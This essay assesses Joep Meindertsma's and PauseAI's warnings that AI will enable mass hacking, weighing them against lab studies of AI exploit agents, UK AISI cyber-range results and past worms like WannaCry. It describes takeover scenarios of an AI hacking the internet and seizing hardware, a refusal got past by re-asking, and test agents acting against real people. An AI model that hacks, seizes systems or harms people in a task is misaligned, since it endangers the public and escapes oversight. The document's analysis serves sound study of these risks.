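# Joep Meindertsma's Warnings about AI-Enabled Hacking

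## What Meindertsma and PauseAI warned of

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch database engineer and software entrepreneur. In May 2023 he founded PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show they are safe. Since then he has warned that advanced AI will make it cheap to find unknown flaws in software, and that malicious people, or an AI acting on its own, could use them to break into enormous numbers of computers. PauseAI has published its own version of the argument.

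Before PauseAI, Meindertsma co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving citizens in decisions, and headed the software firm Ontola, according to the biography that accompanies Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), a podcast interview by Spencer Greenberg. He told Greenberg that AI safety had been an interesting but abstract subject to him for about seven years, until around the launch of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. He then put his job on hold and held the first PauseAI protest, in Brussels, with a group of seven. PauseAI's *About Us*, as it stood in February 2026, lists him as founder and chair of the board and Maxime Fournes as chief executive, so the group's unsigned and later texts are a poor guide to Meindertsma's own beliefs.

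One example illustrates most of the security terms used in the argument. Suppose a web shop shows each customer an invoice at an address that ends in the invoice number, but the site doesn't check who is asking. Anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's invoice. This flaw is a vulnerability because it lets someone do what the makers did not intend. A short program that runs through all the numbers and saves every invoice is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. The patch is the software update that adds the missing check. Until the makers learn of the flaw, it is a zero-day. Public Citizen's *AI Companies Are Recklessly Racing Toward a Cybersecurity Crisis* explains that the name refers to the zero days defenders have to protect themselves. Once the makers publish the flaw and its patch, it is a one-day for every shop that has not yet installed the update. The window of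 vulnerability runs from when an attacker can use the flaw to when the shop installs the patch.

### Meindertsma's statements, 2023 to 2025

Within weeks of Meindertsma founding PauseAI, Khatsenkova (2023) reported in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, an article for Euronews, that what scared him most was AI that could find zero-day vulnerabilities. The danger she went on to describe also requires companies and governments to connect AI systems to power grids or weapons and give them more autonomy. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, then shuts those systems down. Both points are in her words, but she quoted him directly on timing. He felt there was "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine "in the next couple of months". Nobody did, though he had not predicted that it would happen.

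The following month Time published *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, which he wrote with Otto Barten, director of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. They described an AI that improves itself until no human can match it, then pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests. They sketched three ways it might get what it needs, each of which could involve hacking. It could hack large parts of the internet and use any hardware connected to it. It could combine persuasive stories with hacked access to social media. Or it could pay people to act for it, with money earned legally or taken by hacking the financial system.

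They were vague about when this might happen (AI "may be getting close to human level already") but much surer that humanity would lose, as anyone loses at chess to the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the smarter side does not always win from a worse position, since a mediocre player can beat a chess engine that starts without its queen. Carlsen's past games are also evidence that he would win, and nobody has similar evidence about a war between humans and AI. The objection to the analogy seems fair, but it weakens the hacking step of the argument less, because a machine can take over badly secured computers without winning a war.

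*Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Superintelligence on the loose"), a November 2023 article in the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, reported that Meindertsma thought an AI with the potential to end humanity might exist within a year (van Heezik, 2023).

Meindertsma laid out the hacking argument most fully on Greenberg's podcast. The episode came out in April 2024 but was probably recorded around the end of 2023, since he said an open letter from March 2023 had come out about nine months earlier. He said he had a background in software engineering and tended to focus a lot on cybersecurity, which is a weaker claim than calling hacking the most likely disaster.

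Meindertsma said that GPT-4 could already find some vulnerabilities in code, and that an AI with superhuman skill at this could find zero-days in all sorts of software. He put the price of a zero-day at about $100,000 and imagined it falling to a few cents. He thought most people with such a tool would use it to repair software, but a small number would use it to break in or to cause as much havoc as they could. These attackers would have time to act, he reasoned, because defenders need a couple of weeks on average to patch their systems. The result, he said, "could be very hard on society".

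Greenberg raised the common objection that AI had caused no massive disaster yet, so dangerous systems could not be close. Meindertsma gave no date, but answered that the chance of the next training run (the long computation that produces a new model) creating a dangerous AI had in his view passed 1%, which he thought was enough to justify stopping. This sounds far more modest than his remark to Euronews, but it fits what he told van Heezik at about the same time, that such an AI might exist within a year and that even a small probability of it was too much.

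On the podcast, Greenberg raised the criticism that intelligence is not a single scale and that talk of "superintelligence" hides this. Meindertsma agreed and said people should talk much more about particular dangerous capabilities. A model could be mediocre at many things and still be dangerous if it were good enough at a few, such as hacking, so the warning about hacking does not depend on superintelligence.

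By July 2025 Meindertsma was talking mostly about superintelligence again. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, he mentioned that such a system could control computers worldwide and might seize their computing power. But when the interviewer asked for the most likely route to extinction, he talked about machines gradually crowding people out, suffocation and demolished cities, and added, "I wouldn't bet on any one of those." He said that current models were not smart enough for any of this but were rapidly getting smart enough to help with AI research, and that preventing this was PauseAI's main goal.

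Meindertsma was thus describing two scenarios, one in which people use AI to hack and another in which an AI hacks for its own ends. The first requires only a cheap tool and some malicious users, and it is much easier to test against evidence.

### PauseAI's cybersecurity page

Both stories appear in PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models*, a web page with no named author. (Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time.) The version of 15 April 2026 still relied mainly on experiments with GPT-4 for its evidence on hacking skill, so much of the text was probably a couple of years old by then.

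PauseAI says that powerful cyber weapons have always taken rare skill and a lot of time to develop, and it puts the cost of developing the spyware Pegasus at hundreds of millions of dollars. It warns that a sufficiently advanced AI would let anyone build such weapons without a team of specialists. PauseAI thinks AI will "most likely" overtake the best human hackers at some point. Attackers could then disable oil pipelines or power grids, steal from banks, manipulate the stock market, or interfere with military equipment that relies on wireless links and complex software. PauseAI also mentions new kinds of attack, such as working out a password from the sound of someone typing it during an online call.

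The worst case on the page is a virus that uses a large number of zero-days. An AI would search the source code of all operating systems and other software for flaws, and the virus would carry so many exploits that it could infect any computer over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a network cable. Whoever controlled it could steal data, hold files to ransom, use the machines for other computations or switch them off. PauseAI imagines criminals, states or terrorists behind it, or later a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want. An attack meant to disable computers could stop payments, transport, supply chains and power. PauseAI doesn't address the practical difficulty that companies keep the source code of a lot of software secret, so an attacker's AI would often have to work from the finished program.

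PauseAI said that models were not yet as good as the best humans, "so right now the danger is limited", but that their capabilities could jump suddenly. The sentence was still there in April 2026. That year, the group's leader wrote in PauseAI's *Into the endgame* that the worst threats the group had predicted were "no longer speculative".

According to the cybersecurity page, the disaster can happen only if three conditions hold. AI must become able to find zero-days. Bad actors must get hold of the model, whether someone leaks it, its developer publishes it, or they build it themselves. And defenders must fail to patch the flaws before the attack. PauseAI thinks defenders start at a disadvantage if the model is widely distributed, because writing, releasing and installing a patch takes far longer than attacking, and because an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to find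 them all.

If all three conditions are necessary, blocking any one of them is enough, and PauseAI's four remedies follow from that. The first, and the one it campaigns for, is to forbid training models that can find zero-days. The other three are fallbacks if such models are allowed. Developers would have to test models extensively and hold back the dangerous ones. Strict security rules would prevent leaks of the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. AI companies would have to use their models to find flaws, report them to the software's maintainers, and allow enough time for patching before releasing the model.

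PauseAI writes that this last remedy, done properly, "can dramatically improve cybersecurity everywhere". That is a large concession, because the ban would rule out the tool that makes those improvements. The choice between the ban and this remedy depends on whether a company can keep such a model secure while the repairs go on.

The ban also needs a threshold that regulators can apply. According to PauseAI, teams of existing models could already exploit real zero-days, and Meindertsma told Greenberg that it is very hard to predict which capabilities a model will have. He proposed treating every model above some threshold as dangerous. In their Time article, Barten and Meindertsma had set the threshold at models likely to exceed GPT-4, measured by the amount of computation used in training.

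### The five claims

Together, Meindertsma's statements and PauseAI's page amount to five claims:

1. Capability: AI will become better at hacking than the best humans, above all at finding zero-days.
2. Cheap access: this ability will cost very little, and it will reach people who mean harm.
3. Slow repair: defenders will patch flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them.
4. Social collapse: attacks on many systems at once could stop so much of what people depend on that society breaks down.
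5. The need for a pause: governments should therefore stop the training of such models.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. For example, AI could become better at hacking than any human and still leave the world's software safer, if defenders got to use it first. The fourth claim has the least support in the texts. Meindertsma argued on the podcast from society's complete reliance on technology, and PauseAI writes that many parts of society fail when devices do, but neither estimates how long the failures would last or explains what would stop people from restoring the systems.

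### Early objections and Meindertsma's replies

Security researchers were also worried about AI-assisted attacks that summer, though they were less sure who would gain in the end. On 27 June 2023, two weeks after the Euronews article, a group of them met at Google for a workshop that Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison helped to organise. Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2023) wrote up the findings in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*. They thought generative AI could greatly increase the scale, power and stealth of cyberattacks. Several language models might work together, with one planning, another scanning for targets and another running code. They also expected more attackers, because people who had lacked the skill now had the means.

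This supports the second claim and, in part, the first. But Barrett and colleagues' examples of misuse mostly involved language, such as WormGPT, a model that criminals could use for email fraud. Their list of attacks, which they did not mean to be exhaustive, does not include discovering zero-days. They took no position on whether attackers or defenders would benefit in the long run, and predicted only several years of uncertainty.

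Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at TU Delft, raised a different objection, telling van Heezik that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does and gives technology companies a convenient way to avoid regulation. Meindertsma saw no conflict, and said that people who worry about extinction also care about the other dangers. But he admitted that his first draft of a Dutch petition on AI gave extinction a bigger place, and that he shifted the emphasis to bias, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would have signed otherwise. Dobbe's objection applies less to the scenario in which people do the hacking, because criminals were breaking into computers long before superintelligence became a concern.

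Greenberg's main objection was to the fifth claim. PauseAI wants the pause to last until AI is "provably safe". Meindertsma defined this as a mathematical guarantee that a system will not behave in very unsafe ways, such as escaping human control or helping to create biological or cyber weapons. Developers should have this guarantee before they release a model, or even before they train it. Greenberg could not see how this would work for hacking. A model that helps programmers debug their code has to be able to find flaws, and it cannot verify that users wrote the code they give it. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, likewise describes the cyber skills of advanced models as "inherently dual-use", of benefit to attackers and defenders alike. On this reasoning, the only provably safe model is one that cannot find flaws at all, which would also make it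 useless to defenders.

Meindertsma conceded nearly all of this. He said he had no idea how to build a provably safe system and did not know exactly how to define one. He argued that current models were at least "provably not safe", because users had jailbroken virtually every language model, meaning they had found prompts that make it break its developer's rules. This shows that developers could not enforce their rules, but not how much damage a jailbroken model can do, which is the point in dispute. Greenberg remarked that a flashlight is not provably safe either, since someone can hit a person over the head with it. Meindertsma accepted that there has to be some threshold for how severe the danger is, and said mathematicians and safety experts should set it.

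His remaining argument was that democratic governments can end a pause whenever they choose, but nobody can undo the arrival of superhuman intelligence. This is a strong argument about extinction, even with vague conditions for resuming development. It is weaker when applied to hacking, because a society might recover from a very bad wave of attacks, and a pause also delays a tool that could find flaws in today's software.

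Governments had begun to ask companies to test their models before release. Meindertsma welcomed the tests but thought they came too late. He told Greenberg that a dangerous model is a risk even while it is still on a company's servers, because someone may steal or leak the weights, as had happened with Meta's Llama model. Tests can also miss abilities, and users can add new ones afterwards by connecting a model to other tools.

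Greenberg also asked about the companies, groups and countries that would ignore a pause and overtake everyone else. Meindertsma agreed that this was a real risk and pointed to the chip supply chain as a means of enforcement. Nvidia designs nearly all the processors used to train large models, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Governments could therefore track sales and keep the hardware from anyone who refused to comply. In 2025 he compared this to the inspections that accompany uranium enrichment equipment. Controlling chips would limit who can train a new model, but would do much less to restrict a model whose weights are already in circulation.

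## Laboratory tests of AI hacking

PauseAI bases its claim about capability on four experiments with GPT-4, all from the first half of 2024. In each, researchers turned the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a command line or a web browser and letting it work through a task in many steps without human help. Three of the experiments came from overlapping teams at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Models in 2026 are much better at hacking than GPT-4, so these results are now mainly useful for judging how good PauseAI's evidence was.

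### GPT-4 in 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, built test websites with 15 flaws of well-known types and asked a GPT-4 agent to hack them without telling it what the flaws were. The agent had six public documents on web hacking, five attempts at each flaw and ten minutes per attempt. It exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73%). GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, exploited one, and eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, exploited none.

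PauseAI points out that this ability was discovered 18 months after GPT-4 finished training. That supports Meindertsma's worry that tests before release can miss dangerous abilities. But part of the delay was because the agent relied on a programming interface that OpenAI had only just released.

The same agent did much worse outside the laboratory. Fang and colleagues picked about 50 real websites that looked old and neglected, and the agent found a flaw in one of them, a site that held no personal information. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) emphasized this result in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, although nobody knows how many of the 50 had a flaw to find. He also objected that tools without AI could already find and exploit the same kinds of flaws by trying one possibility after another. Fang and colleagues had not run such tools for comparison, so their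 experiment can't show whether GPT-4 gave attackers anything new.

PauseAI's 87% comes from a second experiment by the same group. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 published flaws in open-source software, including website plugins and Python packages. Fourteen were in the CVE database, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and one came from an academic paper. This time they gave the agent the published description of each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts, while a single attempt worked 40% of the time. GPT-3.5, the eight open-weight models and two open-source vulnerability scanners scored zero, but the researchers could not run the scanners on every flaw.

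Without the descriptions, the agent exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7%, partly because it had to find each flaw itself. In the web shop with the unprotected invoices, a description would tell the agent to change the invoice number, leaving it little to do except write the program. Without that description, the agent would have to search the site's pages, forms and logins without knowing which was faulty or how. GPT-4 also tended to settle on one type of attack and keep trying variations of it.

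Without descriptions of the vulnerabilities, the agent still identified the right one in five of 15 cases, but it could exploit only one of those five. So the descriptions must have helped it exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them.

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, offered a likely reason. The agent could search the web, and he found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. The official US vulnerability database linked to these exploits, most of which were only a few lines long. He thought GPT-4 was probably fetching and adapting them. When he gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions without web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include. He also thought that 15 flaws were a very small sample of the thousands published every year, and that choosing ones that were easy to reproduce made the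 result misleading.

Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security firm Eclypsium, was equally dismissive, telling The Stack that the paper "shows no real evidence". The lead author did not reply to a message from the outlet. Fang and colleagues had left their prompts out of the paper at OpenAI's request, so outsiders could not easily check whether the agent had copied its exploits.

Rohlf seems right about what the 87% measures. His criticism matters less for people running unpatched software, because a criminal's agent can search the web too. But PauseAI's first claim is mainly about zero-days, for which the 7% is more relevant.

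The Illinois researchers' next experiment dealt with both problems. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explores the website and decides what to try, a manager picks from six specialist agents, and each specialist attempts its own kind of attack. The researchers gave the team no descriptions of the flaws and made sure it did not look them up online. That answers Rohlf's main objection, whether or not they meant it as a reply.

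Zhu and colleagues tested the team of agents on 14 flaws in web software. IT Brew (2024) reported 15 for the first version of the study. One flaw let any user download any invoice from a shop running the PrestaShop software, much like the web shop example. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, about twice the rate of a single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws. A single attempt worked 18% of the time. Two open-weight models and two scanners exploited none of the flaws. They estimated a cost of about $24 per successful exploit, compared with roughly $75 for a human expert.

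Zhu and colleagues used "zero-day" for flaws unknown to whoever runs the system, which is not the usual sense. All 14 flaws were already in the CVE database, where they had appeared between February and May 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can search for flaws, since it can't remember the answers, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could find flaws that human experts had missed.

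PauseAI's remaining result is that GPT-4 "outperforms 88% of human hackers" in a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden strings. The number matches a result in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4 attempted 26 puzzles from the 2023 qualifying round of a contest at New York University. For each puzzle, the model received the description and files, some standard tools, and ten attempts. It solved 12, which would have placed it 135th among 1,176 teams, in the top 11.5%.

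GPT-4 beat 88% of teams, not 88% of individual hackers, and half of those teams scored 225 points or fewer. GPT-4 scored 1,319 and the winners 5,967. It did better than a typical entrant but far worse than the best humans, which is also what PauseAI said about the models of the time.

Besides AI that works out passwords from the sound of typing, PauseAI mentions AI that senses people through walls using Wi-Fi and AI that makes malware that modifies itself to avoid detection. These techniques are ways to spy or hide, and are little evidence of whether AI can find flaws in software.

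### Exploit benchmarks in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the public tests had become too easy. When Claude Mythos Preview was released, Anthropic found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the abilities of the model, then its most capable. Epoch AI, a research group, noted that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many older benchmarks, so the scores didn't show how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits.

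*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), published that May, is a much harder test. It has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn these into an exploit that runs code it has no permission to run. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string, and a second AI agent checks that it used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

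Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. The companies had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Standard defences in the target software were also off, and turning them on cut the success rates substantially, though not to zero.

These percentages are lower than the 87% from 2024, but the tasks are very different. Most of the earlier flaws were in web software and could be exploited with a few lines of code, while ExploitGym requires detailed reasoning about how a program uses memory as it runs. Anthropic ran a test closer to the one-day experiment, using 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the patched flaws by itself.

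In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, including failures, which works out to about $260 for each of its 120 working exploits. That is far less than the $100,000 Meindertsma quoted for a zero-day, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the model did not have to find the flaw.

Tests of whether AI can find flaws are harder to design, because the examiners need to know what there is to find. *CyberGym* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce a described flaw in a large body of code, and some agents accidentally triggered different flaws. In 2026, the testing firm Irregular ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its FrontierCyber benchmark, and according to Epoch AI the model discovered several new zero-days in real targets, including widely used software and mobile devices. These flaws were previously unknown, unlike those that Zhu and colleagues used. PauseAI's prediction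 has come true on this part of the first claim.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most systematic measurements. It tests models' particular skills with short tasks, and also has a few simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, on which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

Models have improved quickly at the short tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 to completing half. To measure the pace, AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

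In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, as it explained that May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the earlier rate, the length would nearly triple in a year; at the later rate, it would grow almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

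The estimate is rough for the longest tasks, because AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more and had timed few people on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks were too short to show where it would start to fail. The trend doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5 months. The research nonprofit METR has found a similar doubling time for software engineering, about four months.

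The ranges are closer to what an attacker does. In "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. A later version finished it in six of ten attempts and solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

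AISI then built harder ranges with the help of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved this range in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the NCSC responded by telling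 organisations to reassess their resilience.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, though it had found new zero-days in Irregular's test. A model can evidently be very good at finding flaws and still fail to take over a network. The Astra result is the strongest laboratory evidence so far that AI can also take over a network, at least one that nobody is defending.

AISI also measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, which bears on the claim about cheap access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open-weight model then was GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was somewhat weaker but very cheap, with a long run on a cyber range costing an estimated $1.19, against about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It occasionally refused a task, but AISI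 got past that by asking again. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the jump that Mythos Preview made. If they match it as quickly as before, companies have only months to prepare before anyone can run a comparable model without safeguards.

These tests do not settle the first claim, that AI hacks better than the best humans. AISI compares models with the time that experts need, and Shao and colleagues compared GPT-4 mostly with ordinary teams. A model that does an expert's 20 hours of work for the price of a dinner may be more dangerous than a slightly better human hacker, but because of its low cost and scale rather than its skill.

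### What test environments leave out

The ranges have no live defenders. In a well-protected company, security staff and monitoring software watch for intruders and may cut off an attack before it is complete. AISI's July ranges had neither, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had better security controls, but still nobody watching. Thesis9 mentions a set-up error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In May, AISI said it was working on ranges with active defences.

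Real networks are also less tidy than The Last Ones, which experts built as a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal, so there was always a next step for a model to find. This objection applies less to Zero Energy, where the models had to find routes that the designers had not planned. But the 12 successes were all on one network, so they are weaker evidence than one success on each of 12 different networks would be.

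Making tests realistic also creates risks. AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests because attackers have it. In August 2026, it reported that agents had used it to act against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests. By October, it had resumed most of them with tighter controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

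Limits on tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) make models look weaker in these tests than they are. For the time estimates, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models across years. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million, and performance would probably keep improving beyond that. However, AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off, so the result shows what someone could do with stolen weights or a successful jailbreak, which is more than an ordinary customer can do.

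Failed attempts have few consequences in a laboratory. Fang and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if one of five attempts worked, and an agent in ExploitGym can request a fresh copy of the target. Outside the laboratory, a failed attempt can crash the target or alert its owner, who may then fix the flaw. But Rohlf noted that public websites often receive tens of thousands of suspicious requests within minutes, so a few more failures would hardly stand out. Someone who attacks thousands of neglected websites can therefore tolerate a low success rate, while an attacker who wants to shut down one particular power grid may get only a few tries.

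## Past attacks, an expert survey and the race to repair software

### Stuxnet, Pegasus and the price of a zero-day

The best-known cyberattack on a single industrial site is Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet was a worm, malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Its destructive part switched on only when it detected the Siemens control systems used at the plant. The attack may have set back Iran's uranium enrichment by several months.

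Meindertsma said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that Stuxnet used seven zero-days, but the usual count is four. He was probably thinking of the number of exploits. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, cites one count of six exploits and another of seven, some of which used flaws that were already public.

Stuxnet supports PauseAI's point that powerful cyber weapons have been expensive, but finding the flaws accounted for little of the expense. Estimates for the malware and its exploits run from $3 million to $20 million. The whole operation cost $1 billion to $2 billion, because it also needed spies and mock centrifuges for testing. Getting the flaws for free would have saved at most about 2% of that. A worm that only destroys data needs neither spies nor centrifuges, so cheap flaws would cut its cost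 by a much larger share.

PauseAI's estimate that the spyware Pegasus cost hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to verify. Its maker, the Israeli company NSO Group, had about 750 employees, so the figure is plausible for several years of work. But that would be the cost of keeping a product working while phone makers fixed one flaw after another, and a single attack costs much less.

Meindertsma's price of about $100,000 for a zero-day is reasonable for a modest exploit, but far too low for what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, the kind a fast worm needs. An elite exploit works on more than 10 million systems without the victim clicking on anything, and lets the attacker run any code with at least an administrator's powers. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one. One broker's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million,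 so good exploits were probably getting harder to find, though they may also have become more lucrative.

These prices also suggest that hackers working alone generally can't develop elite exploits. Tens of thousands of professional hackers work alone, and if they could make such exploits, supply would be large and the price would collapse. The fall to a few cents that Meindertsma imagined would therefore be good evidence that his claim about cheap access had come true for the most dangerous flaws.

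### WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017, exploits of this quality became freely available. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had spent nearly a year developing EternalBlue, which attacked a file-sharing protocol in older versions of Windows, and had used it secretly for at least five years. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

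North Korea used it in the WannaCry worm on 12 May. WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, with infections doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Before encrypting anything, the worm checked whether a certain web address existed. A security researcher noticed this and registered the address, which stopped most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate the cost at $1 billion to $4 billion.

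Russia's NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers got in through an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used, and the worm then spread inside each firm's network, scrambling files beyond recovery. It infected perhaps 670,000 machines, including those of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but a blackout in Ghana had disconnected one of its servers before the worm arrived. Halstead and Righetti put the total damage at around $10 billion, based mainly on the reported losses of eight firms and the lost revenue of their customers.

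Neither worm needed a zero-day. The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did, which strongly supports the claim about slow repair. Even a careful firm could suffer, because NotPetya also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to get into patched ones.

The episode supports the claim about cheap access less clearly, because both culprits were governments. Anyone could download EternalBlue, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang built a comparably damaging worm before most machines had the patch. Writing the rest of the worm was evidently an obstacle. AI might remove it too, since a model that can write elite exploits can probably write the other parts.

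Plenty of people would be willing to try. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of them apparently just to show off or cause destruction. One, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million machines. Such attacks became rare after software companies introduced better email filters and automatic updates. When Microsoft changed the default update settings in Windows XP, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. So Meindertsma was right that a small minority will cause havoc if they can, but defenders have caught up with them before.

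Both 2017 worms could have done far more damage. If WannaCry had kept doubling for another 13 hours, it would have reached all of the roughly 400 million computers with a vulnerable version of Windows and, at the same cost per machine, caused $3.9 trillion in damage. Halstead and Righetti consider that figure much too high because owners would have disconnected their machines, the worm would have run short of new targets, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion, less than 0.2% of the world's annual output, as a rough upper limit for a worm today, drawing on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's in which tens of millions of computers are infected.

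### The survey behind the 93%

PauseAI supports its worst case with a survey in which, it writes, more than 93% of security experts thought "a far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" likely within two years. The figure is from the *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023*, which the World Economic Forum produced with the consultancy Accenture. They received responses from 117 security managers and business leaders in 32 countries, whom they had recruited through Accenture's clients and the Forum's networks. The 93% covers only the security managers.

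The question was how likely it was that "geopolitical instability will lead to a far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" within two years. It didn't mention AI. The published answers were "not very likely", "moderately likely" and "very likely", and the 93% combines the last two. Fewer than half of the security managers chose "very likely". Someone who thought the chance was one in five could reasonably have ticked "moderately likely".

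PauseAI quoted its source accurately. The wording is from a World Economic Forum press release, *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of ‘Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years’* (2023), which mentions geopolitical instability in its headline and summary but not in the sentence PauseAI used.

The two years ended in January 2025. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare disrupted medical payments across the United States for weeks. That July, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. The survey question did not define "catastrophic", so whether either event counts depends on the definition used. No worm on the scale of NotPetya appeared during the period. The survey is decent evidence that security managers were anxious about geopolitics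 in 2022, but it provides almost no evidence about AI.

### The window of vulnerability

Meindertsma's better argument is about time. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose attackers and the software's maker learn of a flaw on the same day. The maker releases a patch 14 days later, and the share of machines without it then halves every 14 days. After $t$ days (for $t \ge 14$), the exposed share is $2^{-(t-14)/14}$, which stays above 10% until about day 60.

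If the maker learns of the flaw 90 days before the attackers do, only about 2% of machines are still exposed when attacks begin. But a head start doesn't protect machines that nobody ever patches, as the last column shows.

| Days since attackers learned of the flaw | Exposed, no head start | Exposed, 90-day head start | Exposed, 90-day head start, 10% of machines never patched |
|---|---|---|---|
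| 0 | 100% | 2% | 12% |
| 28 | 50% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 60 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |

Even 2% of the 400 million computers that were open to EternalBlue would be over 9 million, about 40 times as many as WannaCry infected. But a worm that picks its targets at random would spread more slowly among those 9 million, because nearly every machine it tried would be protected.

The example's patching speed is fairly realistic. Halstead and Righetti think it now takes two weeks to three months for 90% of machines with widely used software to get a patch, compared with about six and a half weeks in the example. They admit that recent data are poor. In one set of figures from security testers, the median time to fix a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2025. So Meindertsma's "couple of weeks" is a little optimistic about defenders.

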